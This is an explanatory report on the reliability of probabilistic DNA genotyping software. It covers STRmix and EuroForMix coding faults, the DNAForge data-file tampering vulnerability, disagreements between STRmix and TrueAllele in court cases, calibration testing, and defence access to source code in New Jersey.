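A tenfold change makes little difference to an LR of a trillion, but it can matter a great deal to a weak one. When STRmix's developers tested the fault involving the order of contributors, the largest change was from 114, which favours the prosecution, to 0.2, which favours the defence. New York's laboratory would have labelled 114 "strong" support, but the developers described both figures as uninformative and "hence qualitatively the same". With prior odds of 1 to 100, an LR of 114 gives a probability of about 53% that the suspect contributed, while an LR of 0.2 gives about 0.2%.

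The developers tested the fault in version 2.3.07 more thoroughly. STRmix's *Investigation into the effect on the LR due to miscode* (2020) compared the faulty version with its successor on thirty mixtures of DNA from known people. The 90 LRs for real contributors barely changed, while the 1,410 for non-contributors varied more. The developers attributed this variation to the low weights behind a non-contributor's LR. A low weight can change by a large factor and still leave the LR far below 1.

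The developers last updated the list in May 2024. In January 2026, the newest fault on it affected version 2.10, although version 2.13 had come out in 2025. The absence of newer entries is weak evidence that later versions are free of faults, because some faults went unnoticed for years. The three that the developers corrected in version 2.4.08 had been in every earlier version.

### The Queensland cases

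In December 2014, Queensland's health department noticed that STRmix had given two slightly different LRs for the same person and the same three-person mixture. One came from an ordinary run and the other from the program's database search. The department contacted the developers, who issued a corrected version within two weeks.

According to a statement by STRmix (2016), the fault could occur only if the analyst assumed that one known person, such as the victim, had contributed DNA, and the prosecution's proposition also included the suspect and at least one unknown person. It also had to be possible for the unknown person to have the same profile as the known person, and no locus could exclude the suspect.

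This combination arises mainly when an analyst assumes more contributors than the sample needs. If the victim and the suspect already account for every clear peak, the extra person can have almost any profile that fits under those peaks, including a copy of the victim's. In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the developers encouraged the practice by wrongly suggesting that assuming too many contributors was safer than assuming too few.

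In Queensland, the correction changed the LR in 23 cases, and the laboratory issued new statements. The reported LR stayed the same in another 37 cases, partly because Australian laboratories report no LR above 100 billion, so a fall from 5 trillion to 500 billion would not appear in a report. Buckleton and colleagues call the 23 changes minor but do not have the figures.

South Australia's laboratory provides the best indication of how much the faults changed results. Out of about 17,000 calculations, it identified 15 that met the conditions and moved in the defendant's favour when recalculated. It reissued five statements containing six likelihood ratios. Four of the six had been 25 or less, and the correction at most halved them. The fifth fell from about 12.6 million to 500,000, which would have lost it SWGDAM's label of "very strong" support. The sixth fell from about 16 billion to 2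 billion. Normal variation between runs may account for some of each change.

New Zealand's forensic institute selected seven of about 3,700 profiles for further review. Five likelihood ratios fell by a factor of ten, and the evidence in the other two cases dropped one level on the verbal scale. The institute decided that neither drop significantly affected the case, and it reissued no statements.

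The developers had expected errors in both directions, but the changes they reported from South Australia and New Zealand all favoured the defendant, so the faulty version had overstated the evidence. As of March 2016, they knew of no false inclusion or retrial in either country. The two laboratories that made these checks employed STRmix's developers, so the checks were not independent.

### The developers' case for testing

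Buckleton and colleagues traced how people discovered the first fourteen STRmix faults. Users or developers noticed three because a result looked odd in ordinary use. They found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Nobody found any of the fourteen by reading the source code or through a court case. The developers conclude that testing and use expose faults, and that reading the code helps mainly once someone knows where to look.

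Known-source samples are important to this argument, but knowing who contributed is often not enough. A whole mixture may have no single correct LR, so the tester may also have to check the calculation one locus at a time. Buckleton and colleagues give an example from EuroForMix, a program whose source code is public. For one real contributor to a four-person mixture, EuroForMix gave an LR of about 0.02, while STRmix gave about 60 billion billion. At one locus, a person could read the contributor's genotype straight from the chart, and under the accepted model that genotype gave an LR of about 155. EuroForMix's LR at that locus was about 1 in 590,000, which was clearly wrong.

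EuroForMix's developer found and corrected the error. Buckleton and colleagues then compared the faulty and corrected versions on thirteen mixtures. The LR changed by more than a factor of 1,000 for 9 of the 52 real contributors and for 718 of the 3,198 comparisons with other people. Faults in this kind of software can therefore have large effects. The program's original validation had missed the error, probably because the testers had not run the relevant four-person mixtures or had not examined the results closely enough.

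The example also supports the developers' doubts about code review. EuroForMix's code was public, and they struggled to see the error even after its developer pointed them to the right lines. They also report that no faults have been found by reading STRmix's code, but this is weaker evidence because outside reviewers usually worked under supervision and with limited time. They accept that a reviewer could have found New York's undisclosed function, and they support a defendant's right to have the code examined, although the conditions for examining it are still disputed.

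### What testing can miss

STRmix's developers have also compared their own faults with four well-known software failures. *What can forensic probabilistic genotyping software developers learn* (2021) covers the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter and the Kerberos security program. The review describes testing as the primary method for detecting faults, but concludes that it could have helped only with the orbiter and Kerberos, not with the Therac-25 and 737 MAX failures, which killed people.

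STRmix versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 had a timing fault that depended on details such as the type of disk in the computer. In the worst case, it changed the correction for shared ancestry. The program printed the value it had used, so an analyst who checked the report could have caught the error. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, also had a timing fault. It appeared only when an operator changed the beam settings within the first eight seconds, so a tester who typed slowly would never have seen it.

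Buckleton and colleagues count the Therac-25 fault among those that people detected through testing or use, but by then patients had already received overdoses. Their injuries at least gave doctors a reason to investigate. An overstated likelihood ratio gives no comparable warning because it looks like any other, and a defendant who knows it is misleading may be unable to prove it.

South Australia's figures show how easily a test can miss a rare fault. The Queensland fault lowered the LR on recalculation in 15 of about 17,000 calculations, or roughly one in 1,100. If a laboratory tests 300 mixtures that resemble its casework, the chance that none of them triggers such a fault is:

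(1 − 15/17,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

The laboratory would need about 3,400 mixtures for a 95% chance of including at least one affected by the fault. Even then, the tester might miss the fault, because the LR would usually be within a factor of ten of the correct figure, which the tester would not know. The 1 / x limit would not help much, because a tenfold overstatement in one calculation out of 1,100 barely changes how often non-contributors receive large LRs. Buckleton and colleagues agree that the Queensland fault was "likely to be missed by testing" and doubt that code review would have caught it.

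Nott reports in *A Critical Safeguard for the Accused* that NIST released a kit of difficult DNA samples in February 2026 so that laboratories could test their instruments and software on something closer to real evidence. The kit will help expose programs that handle poor samples badly, but it is less likely to expose a fault that also depends on an analyst's assumptions or on the length of a run.

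The storage fault appeared only when a run took more than about 2.15 billion steps. Most of these runs ended in an error message, but a few finished with a wrong LR that was usually too low and could exclude a real contributor. Such an error can harm a defendant if it excludes the actual culprit. The developers had corrected the fault in the 2.3 series, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. Tests therefore have to be repeated on each new version.

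### Data files that could change without a trace

Even a program with no coding faults can produce wrong results if its input is wrong. The 737 MAX's flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading. A DNA program's input starts as a file from the genetic analyzer, the instrument that separates the copied DNA by length. The file holds the raw signal, which other software turns into the chart of peaks.

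In April 2026 researchers showed that someone could alter these files after the instrument had created them, and that common analysis software would open the altered files without a warning. They reported the weakness to the vendor, Thermo Fisher Scientific, on 1 May and made it public on 1 August (Adams, Gaydosh Combs and colleagues, 2026, *The DNAForge Vulnerability*). Nathaniel Adams, who had reviewed New York's code, led the research. He worked with Laura Gaydosh Combs, a forensic scientist at the University of New Haven; Kevin Dyer, a security engineer; and Dan Krane, a biologist at Wright State University. Three of the four also work as expert consultants, but the vendor confirmed their finding.

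*The DNAForge Vulnerability* (2026), a University of New Haven white paper by the same researchers, explains that an altered file could make one person's sample look like a mixture, or add or remove an apparent contributor. The file formats have been widely used for about thirty years. Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* says most American crime laboratories use the kind of software affected to read DNA evidence. It adds that a person would need local or remote access to a laboratory's servers to change the files there, and that AI tools have made such tampering much easier.

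The vendor, Thermo Fisher Scientific, responded on 31 July with a security bulletin, *Unknown File Modification Risk for Applied Biosystems™ Human Identification Software* (2026), which rated the risk as high. The company's software updates add a digital signature, a code that stops matching the file if anyone changes it. Three older data-collection programs will not receive an update because the company no longer supports them. For laboratories that cannot install the updates, the bulletin recommends restricting access, storing files securely and recording who has handled them.

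Laboratory organisations also began to coordinate a response. CFSO, a consortium of forensic science bodies, announced in its *Flash Brief* (2026) on 12 August that it had formed a working group with Thermo Fisher, the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors and another forensic body. It also set up a website with notices from the vendor, the researchers, the laboratory directors and the FBI.

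Nobody has identified a case in which someone exploited the weakness, and Thermo Fisher told its customers that it knew of none. The researchers stress that their finding does not make DNA testing unreliable or show that any particular file is false. But the lack of known cases is limited reassurance, because the changes would be so hard to detect.

The need for access to a laboratory's systems hinders outsiders, but not staff. *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA* (Miller, 2026) reports that a former forensic analyst received a prison sentence in September 2026 for tampering with evidence. Forensic Magazine's *Concerns Over CBI's Response to DNA Scandal as Murder Cases Impacted* says the analyst, Yvonne Woods, altered or left out test results and deleted data showing male DNA in sexual assault samples. The state bureau had by then identified 809 affected cases.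 It began its audit after an intern noticed anomalies in 2023, although records show concerns about her work from 2014. Nothing connects her case to the file weakness, but it shows that a trusted employee can tamper with DNA results for years.

### Why a sound LR program cannot repair altered input

When a DNA program calculates a likelihood ratio (LR), it treats the data file as the findings, and neither of the two propositions it compares normally includes the possibility that someone changed the file.

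Suppose a chart from a sample with plenty of DNA originally showed only alleles C and D at a locus. A suspect with alleles A and B would not fit, and the LR would be close to zero. If someone altered the file to show four equal peaks, for A, B, C and D, the calculation from the earlier example would give an LR of 4.2 in favour of his having contributed. Similar changes at twenty loci could produce a combined LR of about a trillion, even though the program would have done the arithmetic correctly each time.

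Running the file through a second program would not solve the problem, because that program would start from the same false peaks. Known-source tests would still show that the software worked, and a code review would find nothing wrong. According to the University of New Haven's white paper, even expert review of the data is unlikely to reveal tampering without a trustworthy earlier record to compare it with, such as a digital fingerprint of the original file.

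If some of the physical sample remains, a laboratory can test it again and compare the results. If none remains, an expert has to rely on instrument logs, analysts' notes and records of who handled the file. The new signatures cannot show whether someone changed an older file before the update. Adams and colleagues expect reviews of past cases to be difficult because laboratories differ in what data and software they have kept.

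## One DNA sample, two programs, two different answers

Two programs can analyze the same untampered data and give very different likelihood ratios (LRs), even when neither has a known fault. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal criminal case in which this happened. For one item of evidence, STRmix gave an LR of 24, while TrueAllele gave LRs from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the population database.

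Both programs' figures favour the defendant, but they differ in strength by a factor of at least 50,000. William Thompson, a lawyer and emeritus professor of psychology, expresses them as support for the proposition that the defendant did not contribute to the sample. With the prosecution's proposition on top, as in the earlier formula, STRmix's LR is 1/24 and TrueAllele's is 1/1.2 million or less.

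### A drug case in California

The defence in a drug possession case had a private laboratory use STRmix to analyse DNA from the outside of a plastic bag used as packaging. According to Cybergenetics' *Reply to nonresponsive Thompson response* (2023), the defendant then asked Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, to examine the same data. The prosecutor, with Thompson as a consultant, challenged the STRmix result at a *Daubert* hearing. The judge never ruled on the challenge. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge, and the court accepted a plea in March 2023.

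Suppose the other evidence had made the odds 10 to 1 that the man's DNA was on the bag. An LR of 1/24 would lower the probability to about 29%, and an LR of 1/1.2 million would lower it to about 1 in 120,000.

Even the figure of 24 overstates what STRmix calculated. The program puts a margin of uncertainty around its LR, and the laboratory reported the lower end. That is cautious when the evidence points towards the defendant, but when the LR is below 1, the lower end favours exclusion most. Thompson objected to reporting the lower end in this case. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023) gives the central estimate as 0.11, or about 1/9. With the same prior odds, that estimate gives a probability of about 52%.

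Kalafut and co-authors, including John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, reply that the court had access to both bounds and that they know of no guidance on which to report when the LR is below 1. STRmix does not show its users the upper bound. They also have "much sympathy" with the view that laboratories should report the best estimate without the bounds.

### How much of the chart each program used

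Laboratories measure the height of a peak in relative fluorescence units (rfu). This laboratory's protocol ignored peaks below 40 rfu, which left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 of the 21 loci. TrueAllele used ten peaks at every locus, 210 in all. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) attribute the gap between the two likelihood ratios to this difference. Mark Perlin invented TrueAllele and heads Cybergenetics.

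The company tested its explanation by running STRmix on the same data at ten thresholds. Cybergenetics' *All mixed up*, a conference poster, gives the results as logarithms. Converted to ordinary numbers, six of them are:

| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | Central LR | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 1/3.4 | 1/12 |
| 60 | 16 | 1/4.9 | 1/9.4 |
| 40 | 24 | 1/14 | 1/24 |
| 30 | 29 | 1/740 | 1/2,400 |
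| 20 | 38 | 1/30.5 million | 1/7.3 trillion |
| 10 | 54 | 1/4.8 million | 1/2.2 trillion |

Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 rfu added 14 peaks and changed the central LR by a factor of about two million. At 10 rfu, STRmix's LR was close to TrueAllele's. Kalafut and colleagues ran their own test at 25 rfu and got an LR of about 1/125,000, compared with the 1/1.7 million they give for TrueAllele. Two rival groups therefore found that the input accounts for most of the gap between the two programs' results. The table also supports Thompson's objection to the lower bound, which at 10 rfu is more than 400,000 times smaller than the central estimate.

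Perlin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that more data yielded more information. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks but weakened the exclusion by a factor of six. With all 210 peaks, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of zero, which would mean the exclusion was absolutely certain. Two people can have at most four alleles between them at a locus, so at least six of the ten peaks that TrueAllele used at each locus had to be stutter or noise. TrueAllele models that noise, whereas STRmix relies on the laboratory to remove most of it beforehand.

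TrueAllele's results were not very stable either. The program separates a mixture into inferred contributors and compares the defendant with each of them. The poster lists LRs for two contributors in each of three runs, and the six values range from about 1/9,000 to 1/4,000,000,000. Cybergenetics averaged their logarithms, which gives an LR of about 1/2,000,000.

### How small differences multiply

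A program multiplies the LRs from all the loci, so small differences between two programs at each locus can produce a large difference in the overall LR. If one program's LR is 1.67 times the other's at each of 21 loci, its overall LR is about 50,000 times as large.

Thompson traced the disagreement locus by locus. The test by Kalafut and colleagues at 25 rfu shows how two loci can dominate the result. At the locus D22S1045, only one peak, a tall one for allele 15, exceeded the laboratory's threshold of 40 rfu. With no other peak visible, the other contributor could have had almost any genotype, and the defendant's alleles might have dropped out. Lowering the threshold to 25 rfu revealed a fainter peak for an allele that the defendant does not carry. That peak had to be a stray if he was the other contributor, so the LR at the locus was 0.031.

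Much the same happened at D2S441, where the LR was 0.022. Together, these two loci give:

0.022 × 0.031 ≈ 0.00068, or about 1/1,500

No other locus had an LR below 0.31, which is weak evidence by itself. But together the remaining loci contributed a further factor of about 1/85, roughly what four loci at 0.31 would produce. Multiplying the LRs for all the loci gives the total of about 1/125,000.

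Eleven peaks lay between 25 and 40 rfu. The defendant had the alleles for four of them but not for the other seven. Kalafut and colleagues say that Thompson suggested a lower threshold during the case because he could see faint peaks that matched the defendant. The prosecutor asked for a rerun at a lower threshold, but the later results suggest that it would have strengthened the defence.

### Mixture ratios and the models

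Thompson also pointed to the programs' different estimates of how much DNA each of the two people had contributed. In Cybergenetics' run of STRmix at 40 rfu, the mixture weight was 19%, which implies a split of roughly four to one. TrueAllele's three runs gave a much more even split, between 45:55 and 60:40.

At the locus D10S1248, for example, the peaks for alleles 13, 14 and 16 were 191, 56 and 185 rfu. If one person left four times as much DNA as the other, that person probably has the genotype 13,16 and the low peak comes from the other person. If they left equal amounts, the low peak needs another explanation, such as uneven copying, and the program has to spread its weights over more genotype combinations. A defendant's LR then changes depending on which combinations include his genotype.

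Perlin and colleagues respond that 24 peaks were too few for STRmix to estimate the proportions, and that Thompson looked at a few unrepresentative loci where the DNA had degraded little. They are probably right about STRmix. But Cybergenetics lists standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.56 for TrueAllele's proportions, on a scale from 0 to 1, so TrueAllele's estimates did not settle the question either.

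Both sets of developers found the same mistake in Thompson's comparison. He compared STRmix's weights directly with TrueAllele's genotype probabilities. A STRmix weight reflects how probable the peaks are if a given set of genotypes is correct, while TrueAllele's figure is the probability of a genotype given the peaks. A statistician can convert one into the other, but comparing them directly can make the programs seem to disagree when they do not.

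Thompson criticizes TrueAllele's "ad hoc" treatment of very small probabilities at some loci. To get the LR at each locus, the program essentially divides the probability it gave the defendant's genotype by that genotype's frequency in the population. A random walk of limited length may never reach an unlikely genotype, which would then get a probability of zero. Because a single zero would make the product across all loci zero, TrueAllele applies a minimum LR, or floor.

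Perlin and colleagues say that the floor comes from a validation study of allele drop-out that they presented in 2013. They add that TrueAllele gave nonzero probabilities to the two genotypes that Thompson discussed. The probabilities were 0.00022 for 14,14 at the locus D1 and 0.00018 for 11,17 at D22.

A floor is a reasonable protection against false certainty, and a supporting study makes it less arbitrary than Thompson suggests. Its level still affects the result. For example, if the floor applied at two loci, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 would make the total exclusion 100 times stronger.

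### Two contributors or three

The analyst assumed two contributors because he saw no sign of a third. Thompson thought a second run assuming three would have been a wise precaution. Kalafut and colleagues looked at the data down to 10 rfu and also found no sign of a third person, although they accept that this does not rule one out.

They then ran the three-person version to show its effect. At 25 rfu the LR rose from about 1/125,000 to 1/20. At 10 rfu it was 1/4, which is almost no evidence. Adding a contributor lets the program assign peaks that don't otherwise fit to that person, so LRs tend to move towards 1.

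A court does not have to choose between the two numbers, because statisticians can combine them. One method that Kalafut and colleagues describe takes a weighted average:

LR = LR₂ × P(two contributors | findings, Hd) + LR₃ × P(three contributors | findings, Hd)

Kalafut and colleagues argue that two contributors are much more probable, so the combined LR should be close to the two-person figure. That holds only if a third contributor is extremely improbable. Giving the possibility a probability of just 1% produces:

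LR = 0.000008 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1/2,000

The exclusion is then about 60 times weaker than under the two-person assumption, which gave 1/125,000. STRmix's method for handling an uncertain number of contributors gave 1/17,000.

### Should laboratories try several settings?

Thompson recommends that analysts repeat the calculation for weak samples with different thresholds and report any significant differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree. A laboratory sets its threshold during validation, well above the noise, because the harm from one false peak can outweigh the benefit of several faint real ones. When an analyst lowers the threshold in a case, the new LR doesn't show whether the extra peaks were real. The analyst then has several LRs and an incentive to prefer the convenient one. Kalafut and colleagues compare this to the Texas sharpshooter, who paints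 the target around the bullet holes. Thompson used the same comparison against DNA analysts in 2009.

Their objection is strong when the analyst chooses the settings after seeing the result, but weaker if the laboratory fixes the extra runs in advance and discloses all of them. Thompson acknowledges that those runs can't identify the best LR, but they do show whether the LR depends heavily on one setting. Here, a court that heard only the figure 24 would not have known that a change of 20 rfu could turn it into 30 million.

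Cybergenetics draws the opposite conclusion from the same data and argues that laboratories should use software with no threshold. Kalafut and colleagues reply that agreement between the two programs at a low threshold does not show that either result is correct.

The exchange between Thompson and Cybergenetics soon became personal. The company posted a rebuttal of 120 of his statements. In *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, Thompson (2023) refused to debate the science in that setting but said he would answer a letter in the journal. He also said the company had repeatedly claimed that he wrote a report for the prosecution, which he denied.

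### The Hillary case

In California, the two programs' results at least pointed the same way. But in a New York murder case, STRmix produced strong evidence against a defendant after TrueAllele had produced none.

Someone strangled Garrett Phillips, aged 12, in his home in Potsdam in October 2011. The suspect, Oral Nicholas Hillary, had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. The state police laboratory excluded him as a contributor to every DNA sample it could compare, except scrapings from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, for which it could neither include nor exclude him.

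The laboratory sent the data to Cybergenetics in 2013. Catena (2016), in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary*, calls the TrueAllele results inconclusive. Kalafut and colleagues quote an October 2014 email from Perlin that is slightly more favourable to Hillary. In some runs the evidence from the loci roughly cancelled out, but most often the total pointed against a match. Perlin wrote that Hillary could possibly have contributed DNA to the sample, but that the analysis gave this no statistical support.

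Prosecutors then turned to Buckleton. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. About 99% of the DNA was the victim's. Across three tests of the sample, eleven alleles above the laboratory's 50 rfu threshold matched Hillary's, and no allele went unexplained. STRmix's developers consider the LR sensible for that input.

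The threshold may again explain much of the disagreement. Cybergenetics says that changing it altered STRmix's LR a million-fold in this case too, and that lower thresholds gave results in Hillary's favour. This is a competitor's analysis, but the California reruns make it plausible. In California the threshold left out evidence that helped the defendant, though the LR still favoured him. If Cybergenetics is right, the threshold in Hillary's case turned a doubtful sample into strong evidence for the prosecution.

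Judge Felix Catena found STRmix generally accepted but excluded its result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on samples produced there. He did not decide which program was right. STRmix needs six laboratory-specific settings, including the rates of stutter and drop-in, and Buckleton had to take some of them from other sources. He set the drop-in rate at zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary, and he acknowledged that his approach was only the "next best practice".

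Catena also excluded a simpler match statistic of 1 in 39 million. Buckleton himself had testified that it was unfair to Hillary because it could not account for Hillary's alleles that were missing from the chart. In a later *Decision and Order* (2016), Catena rejected the prosecution's complaint that it had been given no chance to present evidence on these issues.

Catena tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary in September 2016. Cybergenetics announced in *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) that using all the data "showed he wasn't there". This was a much stronger claim than Perlin had made in 2014, when he accepted that Hillary could have contributed DNA.

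### How statisticians test calibration

Kalafut and colleagues use an analogy from the forensic statistician Charles Berger to explain why comparing programs is not enough. If two weather forecasters disagree, the listener learns only that forecasts can differ. A record of how often each forecaster has been right over the past 1,000 days is far more useful.

A laboratory can build such a record from samples whose contributors are known. It plots the LRs for contributors and non-contributors to see how well the two groups separate. The groups overlap more when there is less DNA.

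A program with good separation can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that the strength it reports for the evidence doesn't match the actual strength. If a programmer squared every LR, the program would still rank people in the same order, but it would report an LR of a million where the evidence supported only a thousand.

The 1 / x limit can expose this kind of overstatement. The same reasoning works in reverse for exclusions, which is the relevant check for the California case:

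P(LR ≤ 1/x | Hp) ≤ 1/x

At most one real contributor in 24 should receive an LR as low as STRmix's 1/24, and at most one in 1.2 million should receive one as low as TrueAllele's 1/1.2 million. If the person did contribute DNA, STRmix's result could be a fairly common kind of error, while TrueAllele's would be an error that almost never happens.

A stricter test checks one range of LRs at a time. LRs of about 100 should be 100 times as common among real contributors as among non-contributors. If a laboratory makes 10,000 comparisons with real contributors and 10,000 with non-contributors, and 300 of the real contributors have LRs near 100, about three of the non-contributors should too.

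Statisticians also use a single score called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for real contributors + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for non-contributors]

A perfect program would score 0, and one that always gave an LR of 1 would score 1. The score penalizes large errors much more than small ones. If the California defendant had contributed, the penalties before averaging across real contributors would be 4.6 for STRmix's LR of 1/24 and 20.2 for TrueAllele's 1/1.2 million. If he had not, STRmix's penalty would be 0.06 and TrueAllele's almost 0.

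Suppose a program gives an LR of 1,000 to each of 1,000 contributors and 1/1,000 to each of 1,000 non-contributors. Its Cllr is 0.0014. Changing one non-contributor's LR to a million raises the Cllr to 0.011, about eight times as high.

To see how much of a program's Cllr comes from poor calibration, statisticians adjust its LRs to give the lowest possible Cllr without changing their order. The drop in Cllr is the calibration loss. Cllr is an average over the samples tested, so a program that performs badly on faint mixtures can still get an excellent score if the test includes thousands of easy ones.

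The developers have argued about the need for such tests. In a 2017 addendum to its report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) said that Perlin had called it mathematically impossible for his approach to implicate someone wrongly. Perlin denies saying this and points out that he gave the council 34 validation studies, 14 of which measured false inclusions. His competitor Buckleton, who was at the meeting, supports PCAST's account. Either way, only testing can show whether a program stays within the 1 / x limit.

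*United States v. Ravel Mills*, a federal gun case, shows how far a calculated error rate can go beyond what has been tested. TrueAllele gave likelihood ratios favoring exclusion of about 1/72 million for DNA on the gun and 1/160 billion for DNA on the magazine. The inferred contributors had left about 6% of the DNA on the gun and 2% of the DNA on the magazine. TrueAllele's maker also reported that the chance of a false exclusion was about 1 in 150 billion for the gun and 1 in 350 trillion for the magazine.

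The government's expert objected that the program often gave real minor contributors an LR below 1. Cybergenetics says the expert put this error rate at 60% for people who had left 1–5% of the DNA and 18% for those who had left 5–10%. For the software version used in the case, Cybergenetics (2025) reports this error for 7 of 20 people in the lower range and none of 17 in the higher.

The company is right that this count isn't conclusive, because an LR just below 1 is a much smaller error than an LR of 1/160 billion. But tests on 37 people cannot confirm an error rate of 1 in hundreds of billions. That figure came from the program's model, and a court could easily mistake it for a measured rate. Cybergenetics says it defeated the challenge on written arguments alone.

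### What the larger studies cover

The most direct comparison of STRmix and TrueAllele is *A tale of two PG systems*, by Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins of Virginia's state forensic laboratory. They prepared 48 mock case samples with DNA from two, three or four people and made 152 comparisons with both programs.

The programs led to the same conclusion (support, no support or inconclusive) in about 91% of comparisons. In 12 of the other 14, one program's result was inconclusive and the other's was not. In the remaining two, the results contradicted each other. For contributors who had left less than 100 picograms of DNA, roughly 17 cells' worth, the programs' likelihood ratios correlated less strongly, with R² falling from over 88% to about 68%. Greenspoon and colleagues reran seven of the 14 mixtures in STRmix at 10 rfu, and the likelihood ratios for these contributors moved closer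 to TrueAllele's.

The California result therefore fits a wider pattern. The programs usually agree when there is plenty of DNA, and much of their disagreement over faint samples comes from the threshold. Two contradictions in 152 comparisons is a low rate, but laboratories use these programs in many thousands of cases.

Other studies are larger but measure different things. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, an April 2026 review, reports that 31 laboratories validated STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found that it performed consistently across test kits, instruments and mixture proportions. The review also reports that LRs from STRmix and EuroForMix generally differ by less than a factor of ten for mixtures. These overall results don't rule out rare but enormous discrepancies, such as the one caused by EuroForMix's coding error.

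NIST's review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), covers the widest range of evidence: 72 published articles, 20 laboratories' validation summaries, 20 studies in which several laboratories interpreted mixtures, and proficiency tests with more than 150,000 comparisons. The proficiency tests mostly used DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA, so good results on them reveal little about performance on samples like the California bag.

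The largest public set of test data, called PROVEDIt, is more demanding. It has almost 25,000 DNA profiles, of which 5,160 are mixtures:

| People in the mixture | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Two | 1,473 |
| Three | 1,232 |
| Four | 1,254 |
| Five | 1,201 |

In 76% of the mixtures, at least one person contributed less than a fifth of the DNA. The researchers deliberately damaged many of the samples or added substances that interfere with copying the DNA. But they used only 37 combinations of genotypes, so the mixtures vary much less than their number suggests.

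Laboratories set their own limits on what they will interpret. Butler and colleagues give as examples a maximum of four contributors and a minimum of 100 picograms of total DNA. Auditors confirm that a laboratory has done the required types of validation study, but the audit gives them no way to judge how well the method performed.

The NIST team had hoped to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation as a whole, but abandoned that aim after public comments, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare with the reported one. Several laboratories offered to show the team their validation data in private. The team declined because outsiders would have had to trust NIST's scientists instead of the laboratories, and still could not have checked the data themselves. In its review, the team also cites Thompson's study to warn against assuming that different experts' likelihood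 ratios will be close enough to leave the conclusion unchanged.

### What to tell a court

Although there is no true LR, some LRs are better than others, and an expert still has to explain where one came from. The expert should give the LR that the laboratory's protocol produced, name both propositions and say plainly which one the findings favour. Saying only "an LR of 24" is not enough, because a listener could easily take it as evidence against the defendant.

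Kalafut and colleagues worry about overwhelming the court. They count four LRs from two thresholds and two possible numbers of contributors, each with an upper bound, a lower bound and a best estimate, for a total of 12 numbers. One main figure and a short account of what changes it would avoid this. For the California bag, the expert could have said:

*The findings are about nine times more probable if the defendant did not contribute than if he did. This assumes two contributors and ignores peaks below 40 units. Including fainter peaks makes the exclusion much stronger, while assuming a third contributor makes it weaker.*

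If a second program has analysed the sample, the court should hear that result too, along with any differences in the data the two programs used. The expert should also identify any error rate that comes from the program's model rather than from testing.

The most useful addition would be a record of performance on similar samples. PCAST advised judges to check whether published validation studies cover the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the share left by the person in question. For the California bag, the record would cover known two-person mixtures with equally faint peaks, run at the same threshold, and show how many real contributors received an LR of 1/9 or lower. If the laboratory has no such results, the expert should tell the court.

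## Defence access to source code in two New Jersey cases

Testing a DNA program on samples from known sources can show whether its results are sound overall, but a defendant may also want an expert to examine its source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to produce TrueAllele's source code for a man accused of murder. In 2025 a trial judge in the same state admitted STRmix results after two defence experts had examined that program's code and reported no faults.

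### TrueAllele's code in the Pickett case

One night in April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet wounded a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away, then found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns, and one more from the mask, were too poor for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. According to *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask but did not link Ferrara to any sample.

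No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the state asked for a *Frye* hearing on whether scientists generally accept it. Mark Perlin, its inventor, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the other software it depends on and the company's development and testing records.

Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for the code. He also thought the defence did not need it, because the company had supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications and let people test the program online. The code ran to about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and he estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish it.

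Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms. The expert would work under supervision and on camera, at a time and place the company chose, with no phone. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to hand them over at the end. Any breach would mean the expert automatically owed $1 million. The company later gave up its claim to the notes, and prosecutors offered to host the inspection at their own office. But the state still insisted on the automatic penalty and handwritten notes, and it wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

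Nathaniel Adams, who had reviewed New York's code, said in a declaration for the defence that he could not work on those terms. He needed to compile and run the program, document his findings and consult specialists in biology and statistics. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The trial judge refused the defence request in June 2020, after the two sides failed to agree on an order.

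### The appeals court's test

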